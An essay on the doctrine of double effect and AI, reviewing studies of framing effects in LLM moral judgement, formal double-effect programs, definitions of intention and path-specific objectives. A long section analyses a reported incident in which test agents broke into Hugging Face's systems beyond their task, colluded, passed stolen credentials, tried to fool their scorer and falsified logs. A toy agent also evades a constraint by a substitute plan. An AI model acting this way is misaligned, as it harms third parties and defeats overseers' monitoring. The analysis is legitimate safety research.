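A language model may be making a moral distinction if its verdict changes when a harm becomes a means, but not if its verdict changes when "approve" is replaced with "oppose". In 2025, Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported that language models preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and that their answers often depended on how a yes-or-no question was worded. A model might answer "no" both when asked whether it approved of an action and when asked whether it opposed it. This bias toward "no" is easy to confuse with a bias toward inaction, because in the usual wording of a trolley case "no" also means doing nothing. *OMIT the Action* (2026) therefore asks about each dilemma in several ways, to measure a preference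 for inaction that does not depend on how the question is asked.

In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) measured how wording affects the answers of ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models, using 20 dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Suppose we ask a model whether it approves of killing one person to save five, and separately whether it opposes doing so. Let *p* be the probability that it says "yes" to the first question, and *q* the probability that it says "no" to the second. Both answers favour the killing, so *p* and *q* should be equal if the model has a settled view. The bias is *p* − *q*, so a model that always says "no" scores −1.

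Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored −0.91 without extended reasoning. Huang changed the order of the options and attributed −0.70 of this to the words themselves and −0.21 to "no" coming second. GPT-5.6-Luna, also without extended reasoning, looked almost unbiased at −0.08, but it still leaned by 0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed when Huang replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels and balanced their order.

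Some of the models' views were more stable than these scores suggest. When Huang asked for ratings on a scale, a model's rating of each dilemma varied fairly little across 24 forms of the question. The ratings also agreed well with decisions the models wrote in their own words (a median correlation of 0.87). So a yes-or-no answer can hide a consistent view, and the results of studies that collect only such answers may depend more on how the question is asked than on the model.

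Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Framing Instability in LLM Ethical Stance*, gave 16 models 14 dilemmas, each with a proposed action worded in different ways, such as "They should" or "They should not". Four small models (from the LLaMA, Gemma, Granite and Phi families) appeared to endorse the action 24 per cent of the time with "should" and 77 per cent with "should not". The larger commercial models were mostly more consistent. The figures exaggerate the reversal, since a model that rejects "They should not" may not be endorsing the action. When people read a sample of the answers, they found that the simple scoring overcounted endorsements by 38 per cent. In 13 per cent of that sample, the model's reasoning contradicted its decision, which is another reason not to take a model's explanation as proof of the principle behind its verdict.

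Retelling a dispute from a different point of view can change a language model's moral verdict more often than small edits to the wording do. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B on 2,939 personal disputes from Reddit. Minor edits changed 7.5 per cent of verdicts, about the same rate as when the models were given the same dispute again unchanged. Changing the point of view changed 24.3 per cent.

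In *Framing Matters*, Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) report the finding closest to the problem of redescription. They retold dilemmas in language that favoured one value over another while keeping the facts the same. For example, "a post with harmful ideology" could become "a contested idea raising an open debate". In three small models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, these retellings reversed between 33 and 43 per cent of choices in moral dilemmas, while plain paraphrases reversed 12 to 14 per cent. Calling an ideology "contested" arguably changes the facts slightly. Even so, if a model judged whether a harm was intended, whoever chose the description could probably influence the verdict.

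### Context that may matter morally

A model can change its answer without making a mistake. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, asked 22 models about dilemmas that involve breaking a rule, such as killing a gang leader to rescue hostages. They varied the dilemmas by emphasizing the good that breaking the rule would do, describing the victims' suffering vividly, or making the victims members of the agent's family. Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose to break the rule. Family ties had the largest effect on the 132 people surveyed, at 12 points, whereas most models responded most to the emphasis on good results.

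None of these changes turns the leader's death from a means into a side effect, so someone who accepts the absolute ban should give the same answer throughout. Someone who accepts the weaker version might reasonably care about family, but a mention of screams is harder to justify as a reason to change their mind. Stressing a benefit already in the story is closer to rewording the story than to adding a new reason.

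In *Pull or Not to Pull?*, Ding, Jiang and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models 27 trolley problems, many of them deliberately absurd, and told them to reason from each of ten ethical outlooks, including utilitarianism, deontology and family loyalty. This produced 3,780 decisions. All the models pulled the lever in the original switch case, as did 73 per cent of the public in about 15 million online votes. Their choices were closest to the public's under altruism, fairness and virtue ethics, and more controversial under self-interest, family loyalty and obedience to law. A model that changes its answer because it was told to reason as a utilitarian is following instructions, so the change is weak evidence of what it would do without them.

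These studies all concern what people or models *say* about a story. Hauser and colleagues said explicitly that they were studying moral judgement, not behaviour, and the gap between the two may be wider for a model that can act. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) argues that post-training, the training that shapes a model's behaviour after it has learned from text, determines whether the model acts on its own moral judgement. One of its tests has 264 scenarios in which obeying a written approval rule allows an absent third party to suffer a loss, but the model still chooses from three given options. An AI agent carrying out a real task would have to notice the harm for itself, and nobody would have specified whether its plan needed that harm.

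## Programs that apply double effect

A language model's verdict on a dilemma can change when someone rewords the dilemma. A program that applies the doctrine of double effect through explicit rules avoids this because it works from a list of the relevant events, what causes what, and how good or bad each result is. The same list always gives the same verdict, but a person has to write the list, and two people may list the same case differently.

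### The conditions in logic

Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, wrote the doctrine in a formal logic that can express what an agent knows, intends and ought to do. Everything known about the situation goes into a set of statements, Γ. Each effect of an action has a *utility*, a number that is positive if the effect is good and negative if it is bad. A theorem prover, which is a program that searches for proofs, then checks four conditions:

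1. Γ does not prove that the agent ought not to do the action.
2. The total utility of the action's effects, up to a chosen time, is above a fixed positive threshold.
3. Γ proves that the agent intends at least one good effect, and does not prove that it intends any bad one.
4. Γ proves that no bad effect is a means to a good one.

In symbols, the last condition is Γ ⊢ ¬(*b* ▷ *g*) for every bad effect *b* and good effect *g*, where ⊢ means "proves", ¬ means "not" and ▷ means "is a means to". The four conditions are close to Mangan's. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord also wanted a fifth condition, that the agent would rather not have had to act at all, but left it for later work because it is hard to compute.

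The program tests whether a bad effect is a means by removing the people and things involved in it and checking whether the good effect still comes about. If it doesn't, the bad effect was a means. The test cases were versions of the switch and footbridge cases with two people on the main track. Turning the trolley still saves the two if the man on the side track is removed, so his death is a side effect. In the footbridge case, removing the man leaves nothing to stop the trolley, so his death is a means. The program classified turning the trolley as permissible and pushing the man as impermissible, and the results differed only because of the condition about means.

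This test checks whether the plan needs the victim, not whether it needs the harm, which makes it more like Quinn's revision than the traditional doctrine. It would permit Foot's potholers to kill the trapped man, because they could walk out if he weren't there. It also gives the wrong result even in the simple case of Cajetan's potion if the patient becomes weak before he is cured. Without the patient there is nobody to cure, so the test counts his weakness as a means to his cure. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord admit that their test is far from perfect and becomes less intuitive when the two effects involve the same objects. This is a serious limitation, because the good and bad effects of a medical treatment usually happen to the same patient.

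The condition about intention has a different weakness. An agent passes the second half of it if Γ does not *prove* that the agent intends a bad effect, so an agent can pass simply because a statement was left out. Even the agent who pushes the man off the bridge passes, because Γ contains no statement that the agent intends to kill him. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord know that their program can't discover intentions. They imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person, one of which has learned to like killing dogs. The cars do the same thing, so the program needs access to what each one intends. *AI Can Stop Mass Shootings, and More* (Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola, 2021) applies the same conditions to people, in simulations of an AI that locks a gun when firing it would be wrong. That system would have to determine what the person holding the gun intends, which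 seems much harder than proving the theorem.

### The house that would not evacuate

A program can also apply the doctrine correctly and reach an absurd result. In *Specifying Agent Ethics (Blue Sky Ideas)*, Dennis and Fisher (2024) report such a case from Juno, their version of the earlier system HERA. Both check ethical principles against a model of causes and effects. A person has to build this model beforehand, and the agent can't revise it when it learns something new, as *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) points out about HERA.

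The case is a fire in a smart home at night. The system can turn on the lights, try to evacuate the house, do both or do neither. If the lights are on, people can see. If they can see and the system tries to evacuate them, they leave and are safe. Dennis and Fisher gave people's safety a utility of 10 and the lights being on a utility of −1, because lights use electricity.

Turning on the lights and evacuating the house has a total utility of 9 and is obviously the right thing to do. But the program did not permit it, because one of its conditions forbids any bad consequence from being the causal means to a good one. To test this, the program removes the lights, leaves everything else unchanged and checks whether people are still safe. It could have permitted the evacuation in daylight, but in the dark people can't see to get out without the lights, so the lights count as a bad means to a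 good end.

Dennis and Fisher attribute the refusal to this condition. In the simplified model they published, having the lights on is also an intended consequence of switching them on, so it seems to break a second condition, that no intended consequence may have negative utility. They say many people would have missed the problem, and conclude that developers should check general requirements as well as having the people affected approve a model. One such requirement is that the system always evacuates the house in a fire, day or night.

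The developers of Juno could not agree on how to fix the model. Dennis and Fisher now lean towards treating the use of electricity as a further consequence of the lights being on. The lights would then be harmless in themselves, and the use of electricity would be a side effect that does not help anyone to see. This gives the right answer, but it is an odd account of the physics, since lamps shine by using electricity. Foot's gravedigger could also use this kind of redescription to present the bad part of his plan as a side effect instead of something he needs.

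It might be better to change the condition so that it covers only a list of grave harms. Double effect lets a surgeon amputate a leg to save a life, but Juno put a unit of electricity on the same scale as an injury and applied the condition to anything that scored below zero. Someone would have to write the list, but the system could then evacuate the house without anyone redrawing the causal links.

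### Intention in symbols

In both programs, someone has to specify what the agent intends. Other researchers have tried to derive intentions from the agent's beliefs and preferences. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner (2018) proposed a definition of intention based on these in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility*, and Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) revised it in *The Reasons that Agents Act*. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses the revised definition to distinguish deception from accidentally misleading someone.

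The basic idea is that an agent intends an outcome if it would have had no reason to act had the outcome been guaranteed anyway. Leaving out the notation for chance, an agent that chooses π intends the outcomes *Y* if there is an alternative π′ such that

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′; *Y* = *Y*(π))

and no smaller set of outcomes would also satisfy this. Here π is what the agent does, and π′ is something else it could have done. EU is *expected utility*, the average value of the results to the agent, weighted by how likely it thinks they are. *Y*(π) is how the outcomes in *Y* turn out if the agent does π. The right-hand side is therefore the value of doing something else when *Y* happens regardless. If that is at least as good, bringing about *Y* was the agent's reason for choosing π over π′.

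Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and knows that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the money is worth 10 to him and the fire is worth -1, so burning the garage is worth 9. If he were sure to get the money anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 10, which is better than burning it, so he intends to get the money. If the car were sure to be destroyed anyway, leaving the garage alone would be worth 0, which is worse than burning it, so he does not intend to destroy the car.

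The set *Y* can contain several outcomes because people often act for several reasons. For example, Alice gives to charity to help people, to impress her friends and to reduce her tax, and would not give if she got only one of these benefits. She intends all three. She also gets the charity's newsletter, but it is not in *Y* because the other outcomes explain her gift without it, and *Y* must contain no more outcomes than the explanation needs.

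This definition is deliberately narrow. Like the strict view, it implies that the man who bombs an aircraft to collect the insurance money does not intend to kill the crew.

### One bomber, three graphs

To apply the definition, we need a *graph*, a diagram with an arrow from each cause to its effect. Bennett's bomber, who needs civilians only to seem dead, shows how much the result depends on the graph. Suppose he values the enemy's surrender at 10, the raid itself at −1, and the deaths, which he regrets, at −2. Bombing is then worth 7 and staying at home 0, whichever graph we draw.

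We can first draw the raid as a chain:

bomb → death → appearance of death → surrender

Suppose the deaths were guaranteed without the bomb. The victims would still seem dead and the enemy would still surrender, so staying at home would be worth 10 − 2 = 8. This is more than 7, so the bomber intends the deaths. His regret doesn't change this result, because the deaths lower the value of both options by the same amount.

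We can also draw the raid as a fork, in which the bomb has two separate effects:

bomb → death
bomb → appearance of death → surrender

If the deaths were now guaranteed whether or not he dropped the bomb, people would still not seem dead unless he dropped it, and the enemy would fight on. Staying at home would then be worth −2, less than the 7 for bombing. Guaranteeing the appearance of death as well would raise the value of staying at home to 8, but guaranteeing the appearance alone would raise it to 10, so the deaths are not part of the smallest set of outcomes that explains his choice. He therefore intends only that people seem dead, not that they die.

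Juno's condition about means also gives different verdicts for the two graphs, because removing the deaths prevents the surrender in the chain but not in the fork. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord's test gives the same answer for both, because the plan needs the civilians in either case. But their test is least reliable in situations like this one, where death and the appearance of death happen to the same people.

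The tactical bomber's raid is also a fork, with a destroyed factory in place of the appearance of death. If both bombers regret the deaths equally, and the factory is worth as much to one as the appearance is to the other, the definition does not distinguish between them. Someone who wants to condemn only Bennett's bomber has to argue that the fork is the wrong graph for him. Delaney replies to Bennett that the bomber makes people look dead by killing them, which amounts to saying that the right graph is the chain. Johnston's attackers, who need only an explosion to register on a screen, clearly have a fork.

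Neither graph seems quite right for ordinary bombs. The victims lie still because the blast has wounded them, and the same wounds kill them. If we add the wounds as a common cause of the deaths and the appearance, guaranteeing the wounds makes staying at home worth 8, but guaranteeing only the deaths still makes it worth −2. The bomber then intends the wounds but not the deaths. This would satisfy Cavanaugh, who thinks that intending to gravely injure an innocent person is already wrong, but not someone who wants to show that the bomber intends to kill.

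Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same thing in the loop case. The agent intends the man's death if a single variable covers both the trolley hitting him and his death, but intends only the hit if they are separate variables. They suggest using a single variable when the agent can't imagine hitting the man without killing him. This test is very close to Bennett's criterion of what is inconceivable, so it has the same problem: people differ in what they can imagine.

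The choice of variables matters in harmless cases too. Suppose a student studies to get good grades, which will also get her a job, and she values both equally. Under their definition, she does not intend to get the job, since good grades would bring it anyway. If we add a variable for her sense of accomplishment at the grades, she does intend to get the job, though nothing about her has changed.

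With a formal definition, anyone can calculate the verdict once the variables, causes and utilities are fixed, and an agent can no longer use regret as an excuse. A formal definition also makes clear what people disagree about. The chain and the fork differ on whether the victims would still have looked dead if they had survived. Ward and colleagues require the graph to match the agent's beliefs, so the bomber can't choose whichever graph suits him. *A causal modeler's guide to double effect reasoning* (2025) similarly presents consequentialist theories and theories inspired by double effect as differing in the inputs to a common decision rule.

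But the bomber's beliefs don't determine how finely to divide them. He knows that the blast will wound people, that the wounds will kill them, and that they will look dead. Someone has to decide whether "wounded" and "dead" should be one variable or two before the calculation can begin, and that decision is the closeness problem again. Other moral theories have a similar difficulty. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) shows in a logic for Kant's ethics that a job applicant may not murder her rival, but it first has to supply facts about the world, such as that murdering rivals gets her the job only if nobody is murdering her.

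### Systems without a graph to inspect

Most current AI systems learn from data and have no list of intentions or causes that a programmer could read. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) notes that intentions are easy to identify in agents built around explicit beliefs, desires and intentions, but much harder to identify in learned agents. Some learned agents do not model the consequences of their actions. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such an agent can still act intentionally, but someone else has to do the causal analysis that separates its means from its side effects.

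Ward and colleagues therefore offer a version of their test that uses only behaviour. An experimenter guarantees an outcome and checks whether the system then acts differently. If it does, it intended the outcome. They prove that this test agrees with their main definition if the agent always does what is best for it, however the situation is changed, and changes course only when it gains by doing so. They told GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, to make a user say "banana", and it hinted at a long yellow fruit. It stopped hinting when the user had already said "banana", but not when the user had said "apple".

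Another example from Ward and colleagues is less clear. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, but refused when the user added "I already know how to make C-4". Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions *so that* the user would learn to make explosives. Ward and colleagues suggest that it may not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive, in which case it did not intend to teach the user to make one. Or it may have known all along, and the added sentence made it give more weight to avoiding harm. The test can't distinguish these explanations, because the added sentence both guaranteed the outcome and changed how the prompt described the task.

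Developers can also state the doctrine in ordinary language and leave the model to apply it. *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas* (2026) includes a constitution for a "deontological agent", which follows moral rules whatever the consequences. One article makes it impermissible to intend harm as a means or an end, and "potentially permissible" to foresee harm as a side effect. Developers can write this without choosing variables or utilities. But if a model following it left people in a burning house, they would have no utility value to find and correct, such as the −1 for electric light.

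## Rules on intended harm and rules on caused harm for AI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody had asked them to do this; OpenAI had given each agent a task from ExploitGym, a test in which a model has to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, by exploiting a specific weakness in a program. Many of the tasks were unintentionally impossible, and agents that got stuck looked for ways to cheat.

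OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another and from the internet. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages and about 700 of these joined the attack. OpenAI says in its technical report on the incident that agents ran code on 41 of the machines that process Hugging Face's datasets and downloaded four private code repositories.

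### What the agents were after

Fortune (2026) wrote soon afterwards that the AI "didn't know it was hacking". It reported OpenAI's statement that the models had acted without malicious intent, and Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, told it that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". Carreira may well be right, but many of the agents knew what they were doing. These models write out their reasoning as they work, and METR found that the agents often described the attack in their reasoning as outside their task. One decided to carry on anyway because "task impossible, peers doing it".

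OpenAI says the agents were trying to cheat by finding solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to get their flags without using the intended weakness, but they believed the scorer would read a record of their work and fail them for it. They hoped Hugging Face held something that would help them fool it. OpenAI had set up no such check, so the agents could have passed by handing in the flags.

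METR's evidence comes from the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. METR had other AI agents read these and tag each attacker's motives. They tagged 97 as wanting information about the scorer or access to it, 89 as wanting solutions or records of other attempts, and 21 as wanting to help the other agents. Asked to name one main motive for each attacker, they chose the scorer for about 60 per cent and solutions or records for about 30 per cent. METR warns that these two motives are often hard to tell apart and that it did not have time to check the tags carefully, so its claim about the main aim is plausible but uncertain.

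This disagreement hardly matters for an intention-based constraint, which is a rule against acting with harm as an end or a means. The agents planned to break in to get what they wanted, whether that was solutions or the scorer's code. It also doesn't matter that the check they feared did not exist, because we have to consider how the agents thought their plan would work, as with Roughley's pilot, whose raid succeeded for a reason he hadn't expected.

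What we count as the harm matters much more. The agents intended the harm as a means if it was entering someone else's systems without permission. But if the harm was damage to Hugging Face, an agent could say that it needed only to read some files and would have achieved its goal just as well if the company had lost nothing. At least one agent behaved as if it saw this difference. It had found a way to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines and held back on ethical grounds, but it kept using the stolen access. A rule against intended harm would therefore have stopped the attack only if its author had listed unauthorised access as a harm in itself, or could explain why the access was too close to the damage to count as separate.

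A causation-based constraint forbids causing harm whatever the agent was aiming at, so it would have covered the break-in on either description, provided that damage resulted. It would also have covered an outage a week earlier, on 4 July, when agents used an internal store of software packages at OpenAI so heavily that it stopped working. An intention-based constraint would not forbid causing this failure, which was not part of any plan and deprived the agents of the store they were using to send messages. But a rule about caused harm is hard to apply here, because probably no single agent's traffic would have been enough to bring the store down.

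### An agent with no reason to use the harm

Programmers can build something like an intention-based constraint into how an agent learns. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, start from parts of the world they call *delicate*, which are easy to harm on purpose and for which it is hard to write down what we want. A person's political beliefs are an example. We don't want a recommendation system to manipulate them, but we also don't want its designers to decide which beliefs are right.

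An ordinary agent picks whichever action *a* has the highest expected reward. If *Z* is the delicate part of the world, that reward is

E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*a*))]

where *U* is the reward and *Z*(*a*) is how *Z* turns out if the agent does *a*. An agent with a *path-specific objective* instead picks the action with the highest

E[*U*(*a*, *Z*(*ā*))]

where *ā* is some default action. The calculation holds *Z* at the value it would have had under the default, so the agent gets no credit for anything it achieves by changing *Z*.

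Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1. The short path earns 10, but a person is standing on it, and the agent can push them into a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and collects 10. If the person's position is delicate, the calculation assumes that they are still on the path whatever the agent does, so the short path is worth nothing and the agent takes the long one. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent will use the short path, but it has no incentive to cause the fall.

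Farquhar and colleagues say this agent can be seen as one that does not intend, in Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's sense, to affect the delicate part of the world, *Z*. The agent may still affect *Z* as a side effect, so the method is safe only if *Z* is also *stable*, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do it much harm. They compare a stable system to a puzzle box that comes apart when pressed the right way in the right places but survives use as a mallet.

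Many systems aren't stable. In a simulation, Farquhar and colleagues had programs recommend articles to users who became more interested in whatever they were shown. With path-specific objectives, the users' tastes drifted less than with ordinary training, and the recommendations were about as accurate. But the tastes still drifted, as they did somewhat even when a program recommended articles at random. It would be worse if the articles a user found most interesting also radicalised him. The program would have no incentive to radicalise anyone, but it would earn its reward by recommending articles that did. Farquhar and colleagues leave this problem to future work.

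### A price on every effect

They contrast their method with those of Alexander Turner, Victoria Krakovna and others, which try to stop an agent changing parts of its environment for whatever reason. In its simplest form, an *impact penalty* of this kind changes what the agent maximises to

E[*U*(*a*) − λ*D*(*a*)]

where *D*(*a*) measures how different the world will be from how it would have been if the agent had done nothing, and λ is the price of each unit of difference. A change costs the same whether the agent needs it or merely brings it about along the way, so this is a causation-based constraint, though one that a large enough reward can outweigh.

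Suppose an agent has to finish a calculation on a computer it shares with another team. The team's job has been running for a week, and they will lose that work if it stops. The agent can wait its turn and finish late, for a reward of 4. It can stop the other job and use the memory this frees, for a reward of 10. Or it can leave the memory alone and use a faster method that floods the network, for a reward of 8, but the other job will then lose its connection and fail.

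The designers either treat the other job as delicate or apply a penalty of 7 if it stops. The last row of the table shows a plan the agent has not found yet.

| Plan | Ordinary reward | Reward if we hold the other job as running | Reward after the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stop the other job | 10 | 0 | 3 |
| Flood the network | 8 | 8 | 1 |
| Reserve the memory | 9 | 9 | 2 |

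With no constraint, the agent stops the other job. With a path-specific objective, stopping the job is worth nothing, because its value is calculated as if the job were still running and using the memory. The agent floods the network instead, and the team loses its week's work anyway. With the penalty, the agent waits.

The penalty works only because the designers set it high enough. With a penalty of 5, stopping the job would be worth 5 and waiting 4, so the agent would deliberately destroy the team's work. The path-specific objective prevents this without assigning a value to the work. But it has no equivalent of proportionality, so any gain, however small, justifies a side effect. A designer could combine the two by scoring each action as if the job were still running, then subtracting a penalty if the job is lost. A penalty just over 4 would then make the agent wait, whereas the penalty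 alone has to be over 6.

When the agent searches for more plans, it finds that it can reserve the memory for itself. This leaves the other job with no memory, and that job crashes at once. The team is no better off than if the agent had stopped the job directly, but the agent now gets the memory through the reservation rather than through the crash. When the calculation assumes the other job is still running, the agent still has its memory, so the plan is worth 9 and the agent chooses it. No real computer could keep the other job running without memory, but the calculation doesn't require the imagined situation to be possible.

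This is the fork that cleared Bennett's bomber, but here the agent has no need to misdescribe its plan, because it has found a different plan that does the same damage. The designers could make the memory delicate too, but the agent might then find a plan that affects something one step further away. The designers would then have to decide how far their list should go. The closeness problem is a practical one for an agent that is good at searching, because the agent benefits from finding plans that exploit any gap in the list.

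The agent with the penalty still waits, since reserving the memory is worth only 2 to it. But its search would lead it towards harms that the penalty doesn't count. If the penalty covers only what the agent's own commands do, the agent can tell another agent that stopping the job would free some memory, and let that agent stop the job. Something like this happened in July, when the agent that found working log-in details for Hugging Face posted them for the others, who used them. When METR sampled 30 agents at random, 9 had received assignments that traced back to a single coordinator.

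Penalizing an agent for whatever other agents did in response to its actions would close this gap, but it would also forbid too much. An agent that published an accurate warning about a software fault would be penalized for every crime committed with that information.

### Reading an agent's aims

Designers can use the path-specific objective without evidence of what the agent intends, because they build the constraint into its training. But checking whether an existing system has broken a rule about intended harm does require such evidence, and the obvious source is the system's written reasoning.

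The agents in the July attack were frank in their reasoning, which OpenAI calls "highly explicit" about attempts to deceive the automatic graders. METR found many of them eager to falsify the record of their actions but apparently uninterested in hiding their thoughts, even though a scorer that could read the whole transcript would have seen both. METR isn't sure why, but one suggestion is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on this reasoning, so the agents may have learned not to worry about anyone grading it. If that is right, the frankness depends on how a developer trains its models. If a developer enforced a rule about intended harm by punishing models for writing down bad intentions, the models might learn to leave those intentions out of their reasoning.

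An agent's reasoning can also be frank but too vague to reveal a plan. METR says that agents often had no clear idea how attacking Hugging Face would help them, and joined the attack hoping generally to find something interesting. The agent that did most to extend the break-in thought that even if everything else failed, the records there might contain ideas that would help others. We can say that such an agent intended to break in, but its further purpose is much harder to identify.

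Someone also has to read the agents' reasoning. METR had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, so it used copies of GPT-5.6 Sol to read them. This OpenAI model had also powered about 5 per cent of the attacking agents. The AI readers often adopted the point of view of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacker submitted a malicious change to a private Hugging Face project under a bland and false description. The AI summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI, which METR had asked to review the case, suggested that the summary made the behaviour sound *more* worrying than it was, since the other agents had approved the change. METR did not catch its AI readers lying but says it could not rule this out.

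A rule about caused harm also depends on records, which the agents tried to falsify. METR found faked entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7 per cent of the total, though all of them seemed to be small tests. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. Even if an agent falsified its own logs, its victim could still report the damage. Hugging Face, for example, disclosed the break-in before OpenAI had connected its agents with it. But a victim can't provide the same independent evidence of what the agents were aiming at.

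### Rules about permission

The agents' written instructions allowed them to use only the intended weakness to reach the flag and warned that they would fail if they used any other method. This rule restricted their method and did not mention harm, so it was neither a rule on intended harm nor a rule on caused harm. The agents understood it well enough, and they went to great lengths to make it look as if they had obeyed.

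OpenAI supplies its models to customers with further instructions. Those for Codex, its coding agent, encourage the model to stay within bounds and to prevent harmful actions. In preliminary tests, OpenAI found that these instructions, together with the software that normally surrounds the model, could reduce the tendency to compromise off-limits systems during ExploitGym to less than 1 per cent of its previous level. OpenAI changed the instructions and the software together, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the wording. OpenAI also uses a second model to review actions that need special permission before the agent takes them. OpenAI says this reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each of the July runs it tested.

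"Stay within bounds" is a rule about permission. A reviewer can apply it without knowing why the agent wants to enter a system or how much damage it would do there. For break-ins, this rule seems better than a rule on intended harm or a rule on caused harm. Like a ban on attacking heating plants in winter, it forbids something outsiders can recognise.

The agent also has to know whose permission counts. One of the July agents found that it could send email from somebody else's account and considered writing to the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It first asked the other agents, and one of them vetoed the email because it would mean manipulating a real person. The first agent obeyed. This was a good decision, but the agents had no authority to make it, and the same group also approved parts of the attack. Some agents that were worried reported what they saw to the group and not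 to a human. METR found only a handful that considered alerting a human, and none that did.

A permission rule also does not prevent harm that an agent causes while acting as permitted. If the agent on the shared computer is allowed to use the network, it can flood the network without breaking any access rule, and the other team still loses its work.

### Where each rule is stronger

Even someone who, like Bennett, sees no moral difference between a means and a side effect has a practical reason to be stricter about intended harm. If the other team protects its job so that nobody can stop it, an agent that had planned to stop the job will look for another way. But if an agent had planned to flood the network, its plan would work just as well if the team gave the job a separate connection, because the plan never relied on the job failing. Bratman used the same contrast as a mark of intention.

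OpenAI's findings suggest that this matters more as agents become more persistent. Its models rarely gave up on an ExploitGym task, and they often turned to less legitimate methods the longer they worked. An agent could become more likely to take part in the messages and the attack as its task got harder and it reasoned more. OpenAI also found that it had sometimes rewarded such behaviour in training. One agent, which had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original, found a way to reach it, copied it exactly and received a reward. We should expect an agent to work round safeguards against a harm its plan needs, but it may not resist a safeguard against a side effect.

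This is a reason to take special care over intended harm, but not to ignore side effects, which could be enormous if a capable system does a great deal of work. A penalty or ban on causing the harm seems safer where we can measure the harm and the agent can do its job without risking it, as with the other team's data. It works badly for things that any useful system will change. For example, a penalty for every change in a user's beliefs would stop a model from teaching. In such cases, it makes more sense to remove the incentive to manipulate and accept that beliefs will change as people learn, provided that beliefs are stable enough for this to be safe.

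### Whether moral rules make a system safe

In *Deontology and safe artificial intelligence*, William D'Alessandro (2024) argues that advanced AI systems governed by standard versions of deontology need not be especially safe. He acknowledges that deontology looks attractive as a set of rules for AI because it is popular, seems relatively easy to formalize, and includes principles against doing harm. But he argues that a system can be moral without being safe, and vice versa. Where the two conflict, he would choose safety. In an earlier draft, he said he would prefer a powerful system that is reliably safe to one that merely appears to have the right morals.

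An AI system that followed the doctrine of double effect might never intend anyone's death and still cause a great many deaths as side effects, because it thought its goal important enough to justify them. Only the doctrine's proportionality condition could prevent this, and the system itself would judge what was proportionate. If we were confident that it valued things correctly, we would have much less need for a rule against intended harm.

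*Absolutist AI* (2023), which appeared before D'Alessandro's published paper, is more optimistic. It argues that there are substantial safety reasons for giving advanced systems absolute constraints. We may know that a system will pursue its goals effectively without knowing what they are, so it would be safer if it refused to use certain means whatever its goals were. This answers the worry about proportionality well, because an absolute constraint doesn't depend on how the system weighs harms against benefits.

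The answer depends on how "means" is defined. The agent that reserved the memory could have obeyed an absolute ban on stopping the other job as a means, and the job would still have crashed. Banning every death or loss that the system causes would close this gap, but someone would then have to decide how large a risk must be to count, since almost anything a system does carries some risk of harm. A developer could choose that threshold and the list of forbidden results purely for safety, without claiming that they match any moral theory. D'Alessandro could accept such a constraint, because his doubts are about relying on standard deontology to make a system safe.
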